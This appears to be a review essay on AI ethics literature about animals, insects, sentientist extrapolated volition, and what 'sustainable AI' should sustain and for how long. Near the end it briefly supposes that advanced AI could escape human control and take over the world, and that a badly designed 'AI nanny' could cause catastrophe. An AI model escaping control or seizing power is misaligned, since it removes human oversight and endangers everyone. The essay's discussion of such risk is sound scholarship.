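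Seven models expressed slightly less speciesism than people had in earlier surveys, but were more likely than people to save one human over several animals. They showed no preference between species when the human and the animal had equal mental capacities, and they tended to favor the animal when it was more capable. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models weigh cognitive capacity rather than species, though they assume that the models had seen these surveys in training. Capacity does not easily explain why, in writing tasks, models often rationalized harm to farmed animals but refused to do so for other animals, since pigs are not obviously less capable than dogs.

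The image classifiers made factual mistakes, which anyone should want to fix, but Hagendorff and colleagues acknowledge that the moral judgments reflect the views of a large majority. An AI that followed social choice ethics, with standing for humans only, would be right to share those judgments. Calling them a bias requires an ethical view that does not come from the majority, such as the one Owe and Baum defend. Animal Ethics, in *Why current language models should align with the consideration of all sentient beings* (2026), adds that widely used models affect which arguments seem reasonable to people. If so, models that repeat majority views may help those views persist.

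### How much nonhumans should count

Owe and Baum deliberately do not say how much weight nonhumans should have relative to humans. That is a reasonable way to approach a field that mostly gave them none. But "more than zero" covers an enormous range, as Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong show with the example of insects. Suppose that the moral concern people owe a being is proportional to its capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experience, and that an insect has a millionth of an average human's capacity. There are about 10^19 insects, so their combined weight, measured in humans, is:

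10^19 × 10^-6 = 10^13

Insects would count for as much as 10 trillion humans, more than a thousand times the human population of about eight billion. Their well-being might then be humanity's highest ethical priority.

The conclusion depends on the figure of one-millionth, which nobody has measured. Insects outweigh humans if each insect counts for more than about 0.8 billionths of a human. At a ten-billionth, humans outweigh insects by about eight to one. It is hard to imagine an experiment that could tell a millionth from a ten-billionth, given how little anyone knows about consciousness. A person could also refuse to add up the experiences because no number of tiny discomforts amounts to one person's agony.

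The philosopher Jeff Sebo, whose book *The Moral Circle* is one of three that Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong review, accepts that insects could matter more than humans in total. He gives practical reasons to keep looking after humans for now. People often know better how to help one another than how to help insects, and it would be hard to ensure that insects' lives were good on balance because so many die young. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong wonder whether he concedes more to common sense than his principles justify. One reviewer is tempted to give up the priority that humans usually receive, while the other would rather revise any principle that requires giving it up.

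Jonathan Birch, another philosopher they review, proposes that panels of citizens decide which precautions are proportionate. The reviewers expect such panels to favor humans. They calculate that if panels represented species by population and likely sentience, there would be about a hundred representatives for insects to every one for humans, even if insects had only a 10% chance of having a millionth of human sentience.

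AI designers have to decide how much weight to give nonhumans, a question ethicists can postpone. Owe and Baum's suggested principle does not specify that weight, so an AI that followed it might devote itself to insects or almost ignore them, depending on the weight chosen.

### Extending CEV to all sentient beings

Moret proposes giving animals standing. Moret's "Sentientist" version of Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would extrapolate the wishes of every being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, rather than only those of living humans.

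Moret compares ordinary CEV, which extrapolates only humans' wishes, to a superintelligence that extrapolates only the wishes of its laboratory's chief executive, or only men's. Everyone else might do well if the executive or the men turned out, on reflection, to care about them equally, but few people would accept that risk if the laboratory could include all of humanity instead. Under ordinary CEV, animals are in the position of the people left out, and Moret thinks their risk is greater because humans care less about beings unlike themselves and already run factory farms. A superintelligence that neglected nonhumans could also cause far more suffering than any farm, for example by running vast numbers of detailed simulations containing minds that suffer.

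The AI would have to extrapolate even a squirrel's wishes. Moret concedes that nobody knows what the result would look like, but replies that humans cannot work out their own extrapolated wishes unaided either. That is true, but a squirrel would need far more improvement than a human before it had a view on a question such as whether to settle other planets. The more a mind has to change, the more its final view may depend on how the designers chose to improve it.

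Future beings pose a different difficulty, because an AI that tried to satisfy everyone who would exist after it acted could create huge numbers of digital minds with easily satisfied wishes and serve those. Moret would therefore have the AI act at each moment on the wishes of the beings that exist then, and include new ones as they appear. Those already included would know that newcomers would count too, so they would be careful about which ones they wanted the AI to create. Future generations, however, would have no direct say in decisions made before they existed.

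Yudkowsky has objected that animals' extrapolated wishes might be so unlike ours that we would hate the result, and that including animals would be unfair to people who do not want them included. Moret answers the second objection by noting that past decision-makers could have used the same reasoning to exclude powerless humans. In response to the first, Moret considers whether predators' wishes might lead the AI toward violence, and replies that their potential victims' wish not to suffer would count heavily against it. This reply depends partly on the victims being numerous, and by the same reasoning insects might outweigh people.

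Moret is not sure that anyone should attempt the proposal. An AI that valued digital minds might create a great many of them and, because of a small design error, fail to detect that they were suffering. People who preferred ordinary CEV might also resist the proposal so strongly that animals ended up worse off than if nobody had tried to include them.

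## What work on AI and sustainability should sustain, and for how long

In their paper on sustainability, Owe and Baum ask what AI developers owe to animals and to people who will live thousands of years from now, who have no say in how AI is built. They define sustainability neutrally, as the ability of something to continue over time. By this definition, a dictatorship might be quite sustainable, and a sprinter's speed is unsustainable because muscles tire, though nobody thinks worse of the sprinter for it. Sustainability becomes an ethical matter when someone recommends sustaining a particular thing. The recommendation then depends on what should continue and why, for how long, and how much effort people should make.

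The best-known recommendation came in 1987 from a United Nations commission led by Gro Harlem Brundtland. It defined sustainable development as development that meets present needs "without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own needs." The UN's 2015 Sustainable Development Goals build on this definition, but it doesn't specify which species count or how far into the future it applies. The commission had humans in mind, so forests and fisheries mattered because people need them. An ecocentrist could accept the same definition and apply it to other species. "Future generations" implies decades at least, but it could mean the next three generations or all that will ever live. For example, a waste store that lasts 200 years protects about eight generations but may poison later ones.

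The definition also doesn't settle how much the present generation should give up for later ones. A generation can benefit itself and leave later ones worse off by using up its oil, or give up some benefits for their sake by funding basic research instead of applied research. Someone who has decided how to weigh these interests must still decide whether she is morally required to give everything she can or only a modest contribution.

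The definition also requires little for the future. If needs are roughly food, clothing and shelter, a society could meet it forever while living at subsistence level. Owe and Baum therefore treat sustainability as a minimum standard and contrast it with optimization, which means making the future as good as possible. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute describes sustainability as a "not-terrible thing." But this contrast depends on a narrow reading of "needs." In *The ethics of sustainable AI* (2023), Bossert and Hagendorff hold that sustainable development requires an account of the good life, and that a good life takes more than sufficient food and a roof. On their reading, the gap between sustaining and optimizing is smaller but still exists.

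Many people divide sustainability into social, economic and environmental "pillars," or "people, profit, and planet." Owe and Baum find this a weak foundation. The pillars overlap, since trade is a social activity and everything humans do takes place in an environment. They also leave out culture and politics, and are a poor guide to what helps a civilization last. Air pollution that disperses in days can harm people now and hardly affect later generations, whereas education may affect them a great deal. Social justice among people alive today is often of limited relevance too, though it matters for other reasons. This last point is fair for sustainability in the strict sense, but less fair for the Brundtland commission's definition, which begins with the needs of the present.

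### What the field valued in 2021

Owe and Baum then looked at whether people working on AI had answered these questions. Of the 84 sets of AI ethics principles they had used in their paper on nonhumans, 11 mentioned sustainability. To find research, they searched Google Scholar in September 2021 for "sustainability" paired with "artificial intelligence" and then with "AI," and took the first ten pages of results for each. This gave 200 results, or 153 without duplicates. They could not access 11 and judged 60 irrelevant, which left 82 publications.

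| | Sets of principles | Publications |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 11 | 82 |
| Value humans only | 3 | 56 |
| Value humans and nonhumans | 5 | 10 |
| Unclear what they value | 5 | 16 |
| Mention "future generations" | 2 | 7 |
| Give another time frame | 0 | 1 |
| Give no time scale | 9 | 74 |
| Specify a degree of effort | 0 | 0 |

The paper doesn't explain why the figures for what the principles value add up to 13 when there are only 11 sets. Some sets may have been counted in two categories, or one of the numbers may be wrong. Either way, statements of principle seem to value nonhumans more often than research does, which isn't surprising, since it is easier to be generous when stating ideals.

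Several classifications were close calls. A European Commission advisory group wrote about ensuring "the basic preconditions for life on our planet," and Owe and Baum counted this as valuing nonhumans, though someone who cared only about people would want those preconditions too. They put a document from the engineering association IEEE in the human-only category despite its mention of "environmental well-being," because the rest stressed human benefit. With 11 documents, a few such decisions could change the result.

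The literature search does not give good estimates for the literature as a whole. The two searches returned about 1.7 million results combined, and Owe and Baum's numbers describe what a newcomer would have found near the top of Google Scholar in 2021. For most of the publications they classified, they read the abstract and introduction and skimmed the rest, so they may have missed time scales given later in the text. Even so, the lack of a time scale in 74 out of 82 publications is striking. The lack of any stated degree of effort is less striking, because engineers seldom say how much sacrifice morality demands on any subject.

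### Treating all times equally

Owe and Baum argue that we should sustain some nonhumans for their own sake, for much the same reasons as in their earlier paper. They allow that a human may count for more than a spider, whose life is shorter and less rich. They disagree with each other about which nonhumans have intrinsic value, and this becomes important later in their argument.

Owe and Baum defend a principle of equality across time, under which a person has the same intrinsic value in 2021, 2151 or 22021. They support it with a veil of ignorance, the thought experiment associated with the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose rules without knowing who they will be. In this version, people do not know when they will live, so they would not agree to let one century use up what the others need. If the principle is right, Brundtland's "future generations" includes every later generation,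 however distant. Owe and Baum note that known physics may allow things of value to last for trillions of years.

This is a good argument against counting a harm for less merely because of its date. It is compatible with giving less weight to a distant benefit that may never arrive, since that is a discount for uncertainty. It also has less bearing on extinction than it first seems to. A person behind the veil who is certain to live at some time wants every period to go well for those in it, but she has no obvious reason to want more periods. If merely possible people also stand behind the veil, they will want to exist, and may favor an enormous population even if its standard of living is low. Equality across time therefore requires treating future generations fairly if there are any. A duty to make sure that there are some requires a further premise, which the veil does not establish, that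 additional good lives make the world better. Owe and Baum rely on something like this premise when they describe the distant future as an astronomically large opportunity, and many people would accept it.

Another objection is that the principle asks too much. Suppose that the population stays at eight billion, that people live for 80 years, and that this continues for a billion years. The number of future people is then:

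(8 × 10^9 ÷ 80) × 10^9 = 10^17

With 10^17 lives at stake, removing a one-in-ten-million chance of extinction today would save 10^10 lives on average, more than everyone now alive. Someone who maximized value could ask the present generation to give up almost anything for this tiny reduction in risk. Owe and Baum raise this problem of demandingness but do not really answer it. They call for great efforts, balanced "mainly by the need for reasonable self-care," and add that people have special opportunities to help their contemporaries. That is sensible advice, but they don't say how much self-care is reasonable when so many lives are at stake.

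The calculation also assumes that nothing else will go wrong for a billion years. If the annual risk of extinction is instead 0.1%, humanity can expect to last about another 1,000 years, and the expected number of future people falls to 10^11. The same action then saves 10,000 lives on average instead of ten billion, which would still be well worth doing but would no longer outweigh everything else. Much of the case for putting the distant future first therefore depends on whether civilization can make itself far safer than this and stay that way, and equality across time is not evidence either way.

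### Sustaining and optimizing in space

The Sun is slowly growing hotter and larger, and Owe and Baum expect Earth to become uninhabitable in roughly one billion years (in an earlier paper on social choice, Baum allowed for a few billion). After that, anything from Earth can survive only if a civilization moves it elsewhere. For the present generation, long-term sustainability therefore means keeping civilization intact.

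This makes pandemics and nuclear war central to sustainability, although people who work on sustainability rarely discuss them. Global warming still matters, but Owe and Baum would judge it, like other environmental damage, by how much it threatens the continuity of civilization and not by how much it disturbs nature. This result is uncomfortable for them because they want to value nature for its own sake, and the extinction of a species is permanent but may not endanger civilization at all.

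Until people can settle space, sustaining and optimizing call for much the same actions, because both require civilization to survive. After that, sustaining life from Earth would require only a small settlement founded at some point in the next billion years, while optimizing would require people to expand sooner and on a far larger scale to "fill the universe with whatever is intrinsically valuable."

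What to send from Earth depends on what we want to sustain. An anthropocentrist would send people. An ecocentrist would presumably send ecosystems, and someone who valued only the welfare of sentient beings might send whichever minds had the highest welfare, possibly AIs. Owe and Baum suggest that merely sustaining what we value can require the same course of action on all these views, because every species dies if humanity never leaves. But leaving would not satisfy every view, since humans could take only their crops and a few useful microbes, and the rest of Earth's life would still die with the planet.

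Where sustaining and optimizing diverge, Owe and Baum prefer optimizing, because a generation that secured only the minimum would arguably have wasted a massive opportunity. But optimizing requires a correct account of value, and they do not agree on one. If people secure a minimum and turn out to have been wrong about ethics, their descendants can change course, whereas a mistake already spread across a galaxy would be much harder to undo. This seems like a reason to sustain first and put off optimizing until people know more, and Owe and Baum come close to saying so when they recommend taking time to reflect on space expansion.

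Advanced AI could help control pandemics and global warming and help people settle space, but it could also escape human control and take over the world. Developing it slowly would allow more time to make it safe but would delay its help against other dangers. Owe and Baum suggest reducing those dangers in other ways, including with existing AI, to allow time to develop advanced AI carefully. They also consider a proposal for an "AI nanny," a moderately powerful system that would protect humanity while people decided what to do, but warn that a badly designed nanny could itself cause a catastrophe. The extra time helps only if developers use it, and Owe and Baum acknowledge that competition may prevent that.

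### Farm animals and the word "sustainable"

Bossert and Hagendorff include nonhumans on different grounds. They read Brundtland's definition as a principle of justice, both among those now alive and between generations, and argue that justice extends to sentient animals. They reject the objection that only rational beings can claim justice, arguing that an individual needs reason to act justly but not to be treated justly. Their criticism that Owe and Baum give no argument for including animals is too harsh. Owe and Baum give a short argument and refer to a longer one, though neither argument derives the claim from the idea of sustainable development, which Bossert and Hagendorff try to do.

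These views lead to different judgments about AI on farms. AI cameras already monitor pigs' health, and robots drive around broiler houses to keep the chickens moving so that they turn feed into meat more efficiently. If such systems reduce feed use and emissions, someone who applies Brundtland's definition to humans alone has a reason to welcome them. Bossert and Hagendorff refuse to call the systems sustainable, because they think it is inconsistent to include animals in justice while treating them merely as products. Owe and Baum's long-term view gives little guidance here, since the chickens' living conditions hardly affect the survival of civilization. Bossert and Hagendorff accept conservation projects as sustainable uses of AI, but they are undecided about self-driving cars, which may kill fewer animals on the roads but take a lot of energy and material to build.

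Owe and Baum's argument makes the word "unsustainable" less clear. A cruel farm could in principle run for thousands of years, so calling it unsustainable uses the word to mean "unjust." They object when others stretch the word in this way. It would be clearer to say that the farm is sustainable but wrong.

Heilinger, Kempt and Nagel (2023), in *Beware of sustainable AI! Uses and abuses of a worthy goal*, worry that companies and governments benefit from the vague label "sustainable AI". They propose that evaluators ask whether using an AI system helps the environment and whether it helps society, and then ask the same about building and running it. A system that passes only one of these tests has "thin" sustainability. "Thick" sustainability requires passing every test that applies. For example, an AI that cuts a car's fuel consumption looks green, but cheaper driving may lead people to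 drive more, which economists call a rebound effect. An AI that protects biodiversity by recommending that people abandon their ancestral villages helps the environment but harms society.

The warning also applies to Owe and Baum's proposal. When the future is astronomically large, a developer can call almost any advanced AI sustainable by claiming that it slightly improves humanity's chances, and nobody can check the claim. The test that Heilinger and colleagues propose would at least make the developer account for harm done now. It helps less in deciding what to sustain and for how long. Heilinger and colleagues ultimately care about humans living good lives in a healthy environment, and they give the needs of future generations the same weight as present ones, but they set no time scale.

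### Whether the field now states its ethical basis

As far as the reviews can show, most work on AI and sustainability does not specify what should be sustained or for how long. In *The ethics in sustainable AI*, Kudina, van Uffelen and colleagues (2026) examined 92 papers on the environmental impact of AI and found that only 17 explicitly named an ethical principle or concept. Eleven of these appealed to justice, fairness or equity. Two papers argued against anthropocentric approaches to justice, and two stressed justice between generations. Of the 92 papers, 57 raised no specific ethical issue beyond treating the environmental impact as a problem, and only three mentioned the option of not building an AI system.

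These numbers are not directly comparable with those from 2021. Owe and Baum often inferred what a text valued from its wording, whereas Kudina and colleagues counted explicit statements and excluded work on using AI to help the environment. Their search in March 2024 returned 761 documents. By September 2025 the same terms returned 2,144, so newer papers could look different. But in *Bridging the Gap*, Luccioni, Pistilli and colleagues (2025) similarly observe that researchers who measure AI's carbon footprint rarely discuss ethics, and those who audit AI for bias rarely discuss the environment.

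The consumption they study keeps growing. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) reports that all data centers, including those not used for AI, consumed 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. It projects about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or around 3% of world demand. Consumption by AI-focused data centers rose 50% in 2025, even though the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. Rebound effects may explain part of this growth. New uses also contribute, such as video generation and AI agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text query.

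How much data center emissions matter depends on what we should sustain and for how long, ethical questions that most of the literature leaves unanswered. The IEA expects data centers to emit around 350 million tonnes of CO2 in 2035, about 2% of the electricity sector's emissions. Someone who applied Brundtland's definition of sustainability to the next few generations could reasonably want to cut those emissions. By Owe and Baum's standard, they are a small part of one threat to civilization, and a developer who halved them but made an AI takeover slightly more likely would have made the world less sustainable.
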